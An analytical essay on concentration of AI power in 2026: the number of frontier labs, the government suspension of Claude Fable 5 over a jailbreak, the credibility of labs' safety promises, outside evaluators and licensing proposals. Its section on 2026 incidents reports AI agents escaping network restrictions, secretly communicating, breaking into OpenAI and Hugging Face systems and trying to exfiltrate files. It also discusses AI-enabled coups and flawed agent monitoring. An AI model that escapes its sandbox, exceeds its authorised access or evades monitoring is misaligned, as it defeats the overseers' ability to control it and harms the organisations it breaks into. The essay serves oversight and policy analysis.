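A company leader who wants to seize power alone would have an easier time with fewer rivals. If there were only one frontier lab, nobody else would have models strong enough to check its work or help the government resist it.

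A head of government would also benefit, because he would have fewer companies to win over. With five labs, a president who gained the help of one would still face four others that could expose him, refuse to work with him or supply his opponents. With a single national project, there would be no other labs to oppose him, and he might already be able to appoint the project's head.

Having fewer American developers might help if the main threat is a foreign autocracy. The five leading American developers had a combined 6.1 million H100-equivalents in use at the end of 2025, while China probably had about two million in total. A single project using all of China's chips would have slightly more compute than OpenAI, but only a third as much as a merger of the five American labs. The comparison is rough, because labs use many of their chips to serve customers and nobody knows how many China has,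 but it still gives people who mainly fear a foreign autocrat a reasonable argument for an American merger.

But after that merger, an American president would have only one company to win over. Whether the merger made the world safer would depend on which of the two largest routes is more likely, and the evidence is too weak to tell.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A dispute in June 2026 tested whether a government can stop an AI company. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its stronger Mythos 5 with extra safeguards that blocked or redirected sensitive requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. Only vetted government cyber defenders and research partners could use Mythos 5. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's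 own employees, according to AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), an Estonian report based on one by Bleeping Computer.

Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, including Americans, presumably because it had no quick way to check its customers' nationality. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation in the government's use of export controls. It advised AI companies to consider whether they needed ways to check where their users come from.

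The government issued the order because of a possible jailbreak, a method of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. Anthropic complained that the government had described the problem only orally. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration and found only minor, already known flaws. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic obeyed the order but called it disproportionate. AM.ee adds that Anthropic warned the same standard could halt every new model in the industry.

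The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, the fix was a single safety filter that blocked one technique flagged by Amazon researchers. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviewed the safeguards before the withdrawal.

This worked rather well as a check on a company. Outside researchers found a weakness, the government acted within three days of the launch, and the company obeyed the order even though it thought the order was wrong. Government specialists then examined the fix, and the restriction ended. This is roughly what nonplus relies on when it estimates that company leaders have a fairly low chance of taking control. But the case is weaker evidence about a company that has something to hide, because Fable 5 was a public product that Amazon's researchers could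 test, and Anthropic wasn't trying to resist the government.

The same facts also show how much power the executive branch can gather. Officials shut down a company's best models in an evening, and if Anthropic's account is right, they did it without giving their evidence in writing. The company got its product back when the department that had imposed the controls was satisfied. Customers in other countries had no say. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, said the pause had raised the issue of technological sovereignty and pointed to the £1.1 billion his government was investing in AI chips.

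Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. An administration that can decide which organisations get the strongest models can favour its friends, even if it first restricts access for security reasons.

Anthropic had reason to be nervous about that. It had also clashed with the Pentagon, which blacklisted it in a dispute over using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Mint's *Why Jensen Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia should make Anthropic sit up*. The same column says that Huang, who has cultivated a good relationship with President Trump, was removed as Nvidia's chief executive and returned when Trump personally invited him back. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the Pentagon dispute a warning shot.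 None of this shows that the Fable 5 order was a punishment, and the technique Amazon flagged gives it an ordinary explanation. But companies that see how Nvidia and Anthropic have fared may well decide that pleasing the president is in their interest.

So the suspension both checked a company and gave the executive branch more power. For the 23% estimate, it is evidence that a company leader would struggle to take control alone and that a head of government could put a lot of pressure on a lab to cooperate. The suspension would have been a safer check with written reasons, a time limit, a quick appeal to a judge, and the same standard for every developer.

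The end of the order also didn't restore the earlier situation. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce". Leicht, in *Locked Down*, argues that hurried government interventions in AI are often partly reversed, but that some part usually remains and power becomes more concentrated each time. In this case Anthropic got its customers back, but the government still has a precedent for using export controls to shut down a model.

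### Whether a few competitors would be enough

A handful of developers might be enough to prevent one group from taking control. Suppose each rival lab has an independent 50% chance of noticing that a competitor is preparing to seize power and raising the alarm in time. The chance that at least one does so is 94% with four rivals and 99.8% with nine. Going from one developer to five therefore provides nearly all of the protection, and another five add only about six percentage points.

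These numbers assume that the rivals act independently. If there is a 20% chance that something silences all of them at once, such as a secrecy order, the chance of an alarm can't rise above 80% however many labs there are. The five leading developers are all American companies, so one president can put pressure on all of them. They may be enough to restrain each other, but they would restrain the president much less than five developers in five countries would. Amodei raised a similar worry when he told CBS that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company, and he suggested some kind of joint oversight by several democracies, according to Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*.

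Nuclear weapons are the usual example of rivals restraining each other. Basu, in *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, points out that the United States is the only country to have used atomic bombs in war, and that it did so while it had a monopoly on them. He thinks restraint took hold only after the Soviet Union and a few other countries had the bomb, and that the same may be true of AI. The history gives this view some support, but not much. The monopoly lasted four years, and the United States used the bomb only in the first few weeks of it, at the end of a world war. Rivalry between nuclear powers also led to the Cuban missile crisis.

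Nuclear deterrence works because a country that is behind can still do terrible damage to one that is ahead, but a lab that is behind might have no comparable threat. Suppose the leading lab is three months ahead when its AI starts to make research ten times faster. When its nearest rival reaches the same point three months later, the leader will have made two and a half years' worth of progress at the old speed. Five labs would then offer little protection unless they stayed very close together or the leader shared its best models.

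A few companies could also work together. The antitrust waiver that Mowshowitz wants would give their leaders a lawful reason to meet and make plans. The waiver may still be a good idea, but someone from outside the companies should attend the meetings.

### Whether the law still binds a company

A state can control AI companies much more easily than talk of superintelligence suggests. A gigawatt data center can't be hidden or moved, and a government can cut off its electricity. AI companies also need chips, landlords, customers and staff. These dependencies support the low figure for company leaders, as long as the officials who enforce the law are people who want to enforce it.

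Rose Hadshar, one of the three researchers behind *AI-Enabled Coups*, doubts that this will be enough. In an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi wrote up, she said that checks and balances had evolved over centuries to work at human speeds and levels of ability, and she wasn't sure they would carry over to AI. A small group with a vast and very fast AI workforce might bypass them. The argument over Fable 5 took 18 days and ended with one safety filter. A court case about who controls a whole lab could take years, while the lab's AI kept improving.

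The law also helps least against the larger part of the risk. Courts can rule against a president, but they rely on other people to carry out their rulings, and many of those people work for him. If AI systems that obeyed him replaced those people, the rulings might have no effect. Ball takes his title from James Madison, who asked in 1788 whether "parchment barriers" would be enough against "the encroaching spirit of power". Madison thought they wouldn't be, and proposed setting rival institutions against each other. For AI, this would mean that legislators, courts and state governments need their own capable systems that the president can't switch off.

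### The danger of spreading it too widely

Having many more developers could reduce the danger of having too few, but it would also raise the risk of catastrophe. If each developer had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, going from five developers to 30 would raise the ten-year risk from 5% to 26%. Ball, whose main worry is concentrated power, rejects radical decentralisation for a similar reason. He argues that a world where any malicious individual can easily harm thousands or millions of people also has the wrong balance of power.

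Much of the protection against a seizure of power doesn't require more developers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend giving several institutions access to the strongest systems, checking models for hidden loyalties and training them to refuse to help with a coup. Investigators could look for a plot using frontier-level models that someone else trained. An army could buy from several labs and make sure that no single lab's system controls too much. Leicht similarly wants security measures to distribute some power as well as concentrating it.

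Shared access is less reliable when it depends on a single developer. A parliament that used one lab's model to monitor the government would lose that ability if the lab or the government cut off its access. When Anthropic's Fable 5 went offline for everyone three days after its launch, customers could switch to an older Claude model or to another company's model. If Anthropic had been the only frontier developer, they would have had no other frontier model to use.

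## Testing whether a lab's promises can be believed

When only a handful of companies can train frontier models, everyone else has to rely on what those companies promise. Labs have promised to stop training when it becomes too dangerous, to keep experimental models under control, and to let outsiders check their work. A promise is a credible commitment if others can check whether it is being kept and its maker either can't break it or would lose a lot by breaking it. Few of the labs' promises meet that standard, though some came closer in 2026.

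### Four questions

Four questions help to judge a lab's promise about safety:

1. Can outsiders check whether the lab is keeping it?
2. Does breaking it cost the lab anything?
3. Who inside the lab can stop a training run?
4. Has anyone used that power?

Suppose a lab would gain G by breaking a promise, outsiders would notice with probability q, and getting caught would cost the lab C. A lab that cared only about money would keep its promise if q×C were larger than G. If breaking the promise is worth $500 million and outsiders would notice one time in four, getting caught has to cost more than $2 billion to deter the lab. If they would notice one time in 20, it has to cost more than $10 billion.

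Current legal penalties for breaking safety promises are small. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A $5.7 billion computing cluster depreciates by that much in about six hours. A developer can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change. Losing customers or researchers would hurt a lab much more than the fine.

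The other two questions come from *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), which asks who in an organisation can stop the training or release of a frontier system, rather than just recommend a stop or ask for a delay. The paper says the answer should include a named person, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. It calls the power to stop "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used or tested it, and says a lab that has never stopped anything should admit it.

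They compare this to a rocket launch, where the controllers answer in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. Suppose five people can each stop a training run, and each has a 60% chance of recognising a real danger. If they judge independently, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them will stop a dangerous run. But if each also has a 5% chance of objecting to a safe run, they will hold up 23% of the safe ones. That seems worthwhile when a mistaken stop delays training by a week and a mistaken start could cause a catastrophe, but every false alarm will hurt a lab in a close race.

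### The three measures in "Who Can Say No?"

The first measure is to make a named person responsible for every important decision. Before acting, the lab would record who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still undo the decision, and it would add the outcome later. The public would see a summary, while an outside supervisor would see everything, including the names of junior staff who objected. The name of anyone who overrode a warning would be public. Each AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks with little supervision) would have a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date.

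Recording who made each decision could lead people to choose whatever is easiest to defend. Surgeons can keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients, and a lab executive could avoid blame in similar ways. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want reviewers to judge how someone made a decision, since a reasonable decision can still turn out badly.

The second measure is a supervisor with the power to stop certain actions. It is based on banking, where supervisors work inside a bank that doesn't choose or dismiss them, and can move from questions to warnings to orders. In an AI lab, the supervisor could block a training run above a compute threshold, the release of a model above a stated level of capability, or the use of agents outside a sealed test environment. All the labs would pay into a common fund for supervisors, so that no lab could punish its own supervisors by cutting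 their pay.

Bank supervision can also fail. Swiss regulators had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about it for years, but they never used the strongest ones, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Similarly, a supervisor that never refuses a lab anything gives the lab credibility it hasn't earned.

The third measure is to publish two times for each new generation of models: how long it took to build, and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose contents were fixed in advance. The main concern is whether the lab starts the next model before it has dealt with the problems reviewers found in the last one, which the paper calls "review debt". There is no ideal ratio between the two times. Each lab would also say in advance what it must finish checking before it can take the next step.

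A rough comparison is already possible for Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, or about one every six weeks. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, took about 11 weeks to review how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic probably finished two of the models during that time. METR wasn't checking whether each model was safe, so this isn't quite the comparison the paper calls for, but it suggests that outside reviewers would struggle to finish one review before Anthropic finished training the next model.

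A lab could publish the names, times and rules next week without anyone's permission. Giving outsiders the power to stop a lab would require a contract, and eventually a law, because a lab facing an expensive stop could withdraw from the contract or move the work elsewhere. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that existing theory doesn't establish that their measures will work. Three of the four researchers also work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they would benefit if labs adopted it. A public list of who can stop a run would also show a president or a foreign spy whom to pressure.

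### OpenAI's board, November 2023

The board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had the power to dismiss the company's chief executive, and its duty was to humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

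The board used its legal power but couldn't enforce its decision. Employees had a lot to lose if the company fell apart, including a planned sale of their shares. A real power to stop a training run therefore has to withstand opposition from staff and investors as well as from the chief executive.

The case is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal and concluded that a breakdown of trust had caused it, not worries about product safety or the pace of development. The 2023 board explained very little, so nobody knows whether explaining a specific danger to the staff would have kept more of their support.

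### Promises that depend on rivals

A clause from April 2025 lets OpenAI relax its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without them. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Outsiders could check that the announcement was made, but they would have trouble checking OpenAI's own judgement behind it.

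The clause also makes OpenAI's promise depend on its least careful rival. If each of four rivals independently had a 10% chance of releasing such a system in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 34%. With nine rivals, it would be 61%. So adding developers weakens this kind of promise even if the new ones are as careful as the existing ones.

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

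Anthropic changed the policy openly, which is much better than secretly ignoring it, and there is no public evidence that the old version already required a pause. But a company that can withdraw a promise when keeping it becomes inconvenient hasn't committed itself to much. The old pledge failed on the second question because Anthropic faced some criticism for withdrawing it and apparently little else.

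### The pauses of August and September 2026

Both companies did pause some work later in the year. On 18 August OpenAI said it had suspended for two weeks the reinforcement learning it used to prepare its latest models for release. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, with a score for each attempt. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

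OpenAI stopped another run after an agent got past network restrictions on 20 September, and then said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. At the end of the month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

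These cases are the best evidence in the labs' favour. Someone at each company could stop training and did, and shelving a finished product must have cost OpenAI money. The shelving is also unlikely to have been a publicity exercise, since the public learned of it from a newspaper.

But the pauses don't show that anyone could have stopped the work against the chief executive's wishes. In each case the company decided when to stop and what counted as safe enough to resume, so it's unclear whether a different executive, or the same one under more pressure, would have made the same choice. OpenAI had also released the original Astra even though its outside testers couldn't vouch for the model's safety.

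Employees can be free to object without having the power to stop anything. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises to protect staff who raise concerns in good faith, and tells managers to escalate serious issues promptly. On a Toyota assembly line, any worker can pull a cord that stops production, and nobody may punish them for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the same protection for people who object at AI labs. It would make sense to let more people pause a training run for a day than cancel it, because a mistaken pause does much less harm.

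### What the 2026 incidents showed

The pauses followed a series of supervision failures. Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing got around network restrictions, communicated with each other when they were supposed to be separate, and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face. No human directed the individual steps. Rosenbacke and colleagues take this account from a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly.

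OpenAI's engineers had noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. For about two months, a person with full authority to stop the tests would have had no reason to do so. Giving a named person that authority is therefore of limited use unless somebody also reads the logs and has time to understand them.

After OpenAI disclosed its own problems, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for similar ones and found three incidents, later four, in which its Claude models had reached real organisations' systems without permission. If each incident took up one transcript, an outside assessor reading 1,000 transcripts at random would have had less than a 3% chance of seeing any of the four. Assessors therefore need complete records and good software for searching them, and a sample chosen by the lab would be of very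 little use.

Anthropic deserves credit for the search, but it could have done it earlier. It checked only after another company was embarrassed, which is a good argument for requiring every lab to report such incidents. The problem extends beyond these two companies. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that another developer, Cohere, reported a test in which Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model tried to send a file to an outside server.

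California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. By its own account, OpenAI realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to The Vanguard USA, Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about those incidents. No court has tested these allegations.

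OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. The complaint about unequal treatment is fair, and a company that publishes its failures shouldn't end up worse off than one that hides them. But the reply doesn't address whether OpenAI's assurances were true when it made them, and a promise of constant oversight is false if nobody was watching, even if other labs had the same problem.

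### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators are the labs' main answer to the first question. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this a good step but point out that neither plan lets the evaluators stop anything.

Outsiders with good access have already found weaknesses in a lab's risk report. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI speeding up AI research, and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought, for example, that a survey of how employees used the models provided little evidence about overall risk.

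Six months later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that on her reading the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

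The wording of Anthropic's August report shows why such access matters. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that the speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

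The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to measure. METR used a related measure, the growth of benchmark scores, and estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. The public statement was therefore defensible, but it made the limit seem further away than it was. A promise that takes effect at a factor of two is almost impossible to enforce when the lab makes its own estimate and that estimate can be off by so much. A better promise would require action once the upper end of the range passes two.

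The public can't check METR's work properly either. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his defence that the details were commercially sensitive and could give rivals "a roadmap" for going faster.

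The argument for redacting the methods is reasonable, since publishing a faster way to build dangerous models could be worse than hiding the evidence for a warning. But a company that only wanted to protect its business would make the same argument. A second independent group with access to the unredacted report could tell whether the redactions were needed for safety, without making the methods public.

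OpenAI's first formal programme began on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Depending on what each is testing, they can use some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers have, including source code, training data and unfinished models.

Apollo has the most detailed terms. Six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, testing whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way, though it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is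 glad that credible groups are doing valuable work, but says this doesn't fulfil Altman's promise of employee-level access.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance, so an employee who wanted to warn them about a manager would probably hesitate.

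Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve the members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, which may have made the headline harsher, but the published terms support most of its complaint. OpenAI responds that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

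The table compares three of the reviews.

| Review | Access | What the public could learn |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | One researcher from each; internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary of a 61-page report; the reviewers couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted |
| METR at Anthropic, August–October 2026 | Sensitive internal data, including scores of unreleased models; interviews with researchers | The main conclusions; METR could say what kinds of evidence Anthropic had redacted |
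| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and approved staff | Two reports, which can explain how redactions affect the conclusions |

The terms have improved in one respect since the first review, when the researchers had no independent right to tell the public what was missing from their summary. In the later reviews, the outsiders could at least tell readers when a redaction mattered. The researchers in the first review found flaws in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had since fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified that.

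Money is less of a threat to METR's independence than to a typical auditor's. METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though labs give it free access to their models. But METR can't do its most important work without the labs' permission, so a lab could punish it for a harsh report by not inviting it back. A guaranteed right of access would protect its independence better than more donations would.

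### The White House accord, the courts and Illinois

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies agreed to internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. OpenAI said its November assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The agreement may therefore already have had some effect.

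The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A signatory that broke it would risk embarrassment and the president's anger, which may deter a company more than a $1 million fine would. But a president can choose to be angry with one company and forgive another. The accord could therefore increase the government's influence over the labs without making their promises much more reliable. A board committee would be an improvement if it could stop a training run and its members could keep their seats through a revolt like the one that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023.

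The law is unclear about who outside a lab can stop it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on halting AI systems that are already running, notes that the president's executive order on frontier AI doesn't specify who may order a company to stop deploying a system. The order also expressly does not authorise requiring government approval before release. The government had to use export controls to stop Fable 5 in June.

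In California's lawsuit, Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. If the court agreed, the penalty for a misleading promise could rise from a small fine to a significant share of a company's income. But lawyers might then advise labs to promise as little as possible. Laws that require specific disclosures would prevent that, because a lab couldn't avoid liability by keeping quiet.

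Illinois will require audits from 2028. A legal duty is stronger than a voluntary agreement because the company can't cancel it when it dislikes the findings, but the audits' value will depend on who chooses the auditor and whether the auditor can see internal models. The audits will also start late, since OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher that can advance the field by March 2028, and if Anthropic keeps making two years of progress each year, the first models audited could be several generations beyond today's.

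Auditors also shouldn't have to give a company unlimited time before they publish. On 22 September, OpenAI released the principles it wants outside assessors to follow, which include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A short delay is sensible when a report describes a security flaw, but a fixed deadline would stop a lab from using the same rule to delay a report that is merely embarrassing.

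### "If we stop, the others won't"

The labs have a serious reply to most of this criticism, which is that if one lab pauses alone, the others will keep going and the lead will pass to a company that may be less careful. Amodei accepts that even democracies acting together can slow down only so much, because they feel they must stay ahead of China. Armstrong and colleagues' race model gives some theoretical support to this worry.

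Parts of the record also support this argument. Anthropic was still training new models around the time of OpenAI's August pause, and it finished another training run in September or October, after Amodei had called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, but Huang and Trump opposed it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have made their safety policies depend on what rivals do, as one would expect if they believed the argument.

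Investors and suppliers make it harder for a lab to pause training. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic agreed to up to $517 billion of computing deals in the 11 months to August 2026. Spread over ten years, those payments would come to about $1 billion a week. Anthropic could still use the computers to serve customers during a pause, so not all of that money would be wasted, but customers might leave if a rival had a better model.

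The argument is much stronger against long pauses than short ones. OpenAI began releasing Astra six days after it resumed its largest training run, so a few weeks of restraint evidently didn't stop it from competing. A lab with a three-month lead could pause for six weeks and still be ahead even if its rivals didn't pause, but a lab with a two-week lead couldn't. A lab that refuses to pause should therefore say how large it thinks its lead is and let an outsider check.

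The argument also doesn't excuse poor supervision. A lab can name the people who can stop a run without losing its lead, and it loses very little by reading its agents' logs or letting assessors talk to its staff. Checking whether a test environment is connected to the internet takes some time, but much less than dealing with an attack on another company.

For longer pauses, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a promise that takes effect only when enough other labs have signed it, just as a treaty can require a set number of countries to join before it takes effect. No lab would then have to stop alone. Each would still need evidence that the others had stopped, so inspectors would need access to every signatory's training records.

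Anthropic's promises of 30 November will be an early test of whether a lab will accept a disadvantage alone. They include specific numbers, such as a six-week delay to the main training run of its next model, which makes them better than a general commitment to caution. But Anthropic's models have recently improved at about twice their old rate, so a six-week delay now gives up about as much progress as 12 weeks would have before, and the company will be tempted to start preliminary work under another name. Outsiders would need to see the training records to know when the main run began.

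## Choosing an arrangement and checking that it can be enforced

A government that doubts the labs' promises could decide who may train frontier models. Proposals range from a single global project to more developers than there are today. They also differ in who would be in charge, which can matter as much as the number of developers. Any proposal that excludes someone needs a way to stop them from training anyway, and that gets harder every year.

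### One holder

The strictest proposal is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), by two members of the campaign group Control AI, describes it as the only organisation in the world that would be allowed to work on artificial general intelligence. Scientists from every member country would work in a closed facility on an isolated network, and would build very capable models only once they had good evidence that they could do so safely.

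Everyone else would face two compute thresholds. Only MAGIC could train models above the higher one, which would initially be set at 10²⁴ FLOP. The lower one has no number yet. Between the two, a company could train a model if it convinced a regulator that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low. Smaller training runs would need no permission from MAGIC.

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is very low. GPT-4 used about 20 times as much, and 1,000 H100s could reach the limit in about 29 days. The rule would therefore stop many companies far from the frontier, and the leading labs couldn't train successors to models they already sell. The middle tier might be empty, because Miotti and Wasil admit that experts don't know how to show that a model is safe.

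The proposal also includes a "kill switch", a procedure for halting a training run or withdrawing a model in an emergency. Governments would rehearse it regularly, for example by having OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. This is one of the better ideas in the proposal. A rehearsal would show whether anyone can stop a lab, and the procedure doesn't depend on there being only one developer.

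The proposal is weakest on who would control MAGIC. As the only legal developer, the consortium would set the threshold that keeps everyone else out, and so decide how much competition to allow. Miotti and Wasil promise democratic oversight but don't say how member states would vote or who could overrule the staff. Sastry and colleagues discuss a similar idea, a "CERN for AI" modelled on the particle physics laboratory that European countries fund jointly. They warn that it could be one of the most radical expansions of international power in history, and that an oppressive government might end up controlling it. But they also see an advantage in letting countries increase their contributions step by step, since each would then have less left for a secret project of its own.

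Miotti and Wasil hoped that most major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, but three years later no such treaty exists.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) explores a less ambitious version, a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the big AI and chip companies. The partners would order the next generation of chips in advance, build a cluster in the United States and train one model as a pilot. If that went well, they would pay for a bigger cluster and eventually absorb the remaining private and national projects. Chip companies would sell their best chips first, or only, to the partnership, and other developers would get them a generation later, so the partners wouldn't have to ban anyone else from training.

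Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, expects this to take the world "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one", counting only Western projects. China wouldn't be a member, and some Chinese developers might stay near the frontier even though the partnership would try to keep the best chips from China.

He acknowledges that companies would have less freedom to experiment, that a single approach to training might crowd out better ones, and that the project would be more bureaucratic than a private lab. It would also concentrate power further, so he wants Congress and the courts to oversee it. His closest precedent is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with money from its allies and which became notorious for delays and overspending.

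Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven criteria. He places the allied project first on five of them, including safety and resistance to misuse, but second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements. The one on misuse is based on the assumption that allies could restrain the US government, yet he expects the US to make the decisions and only inform or consult its allies.

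The allies could still leave, which is a serious threat from the Netherlands and Taiwan because the project would need Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories. But Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence. If a president wanted to use the project to seize power, the allies couldn't stop him from using the current cluster, though they could make the next one harder to build.

### A few licensed companies

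A government could also leave the companies separate and license them. Belfield describes how existing rules could develop into such a system. Developers would first tell the government about each planned frontier run. Later they would also have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear plant operators do. Eventually they would need a regulator's approval before each run and each release. A company that refused to take part would lose the right to buy enough chips for a frontier run.

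Licensing doesn't set how many developers can train frontier models. All five leading developers might qualify, or only two. The main advantage of licensing is that a regulator can exclude developers for being careless.

In the earlier example, nine careful developers and one careless one created a ten-year risk of catastrophe of 10.4%. If a regulator refused the careless developer 80% of the time and wrongly refused each careful one 10% of the time, the average risk would fall to about 2.7%. If the government instead picked five of the ten at random, the average risk would be 5.2%. The regulator does better than random selection as long as it refuses the careless developer more than about 54% of the time.

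A regulator may not be able to tell whether a lab is careless, since nobody has a reliable test for that. But it would have more evidence than a regulator that only counted companies, because it could read the lab's incident reports, interview its staff and check whether anyone reads the agents' logs.

### More developers, or more examiners

The multinational project that Abecassis and colleagues propose would add another organisation able to train frontier models. Its members would be countries such as Germany, Canada and South Korea, which have good researchers and some chips but can't afford a frontier programme alone. They would contribute money, machines, data or staff, and could receive rights to the models in proportion to their contributions. Appointed managers would run the project under the member states' oversight, because earlier international projects have lost years waiting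 for everyone to agree.

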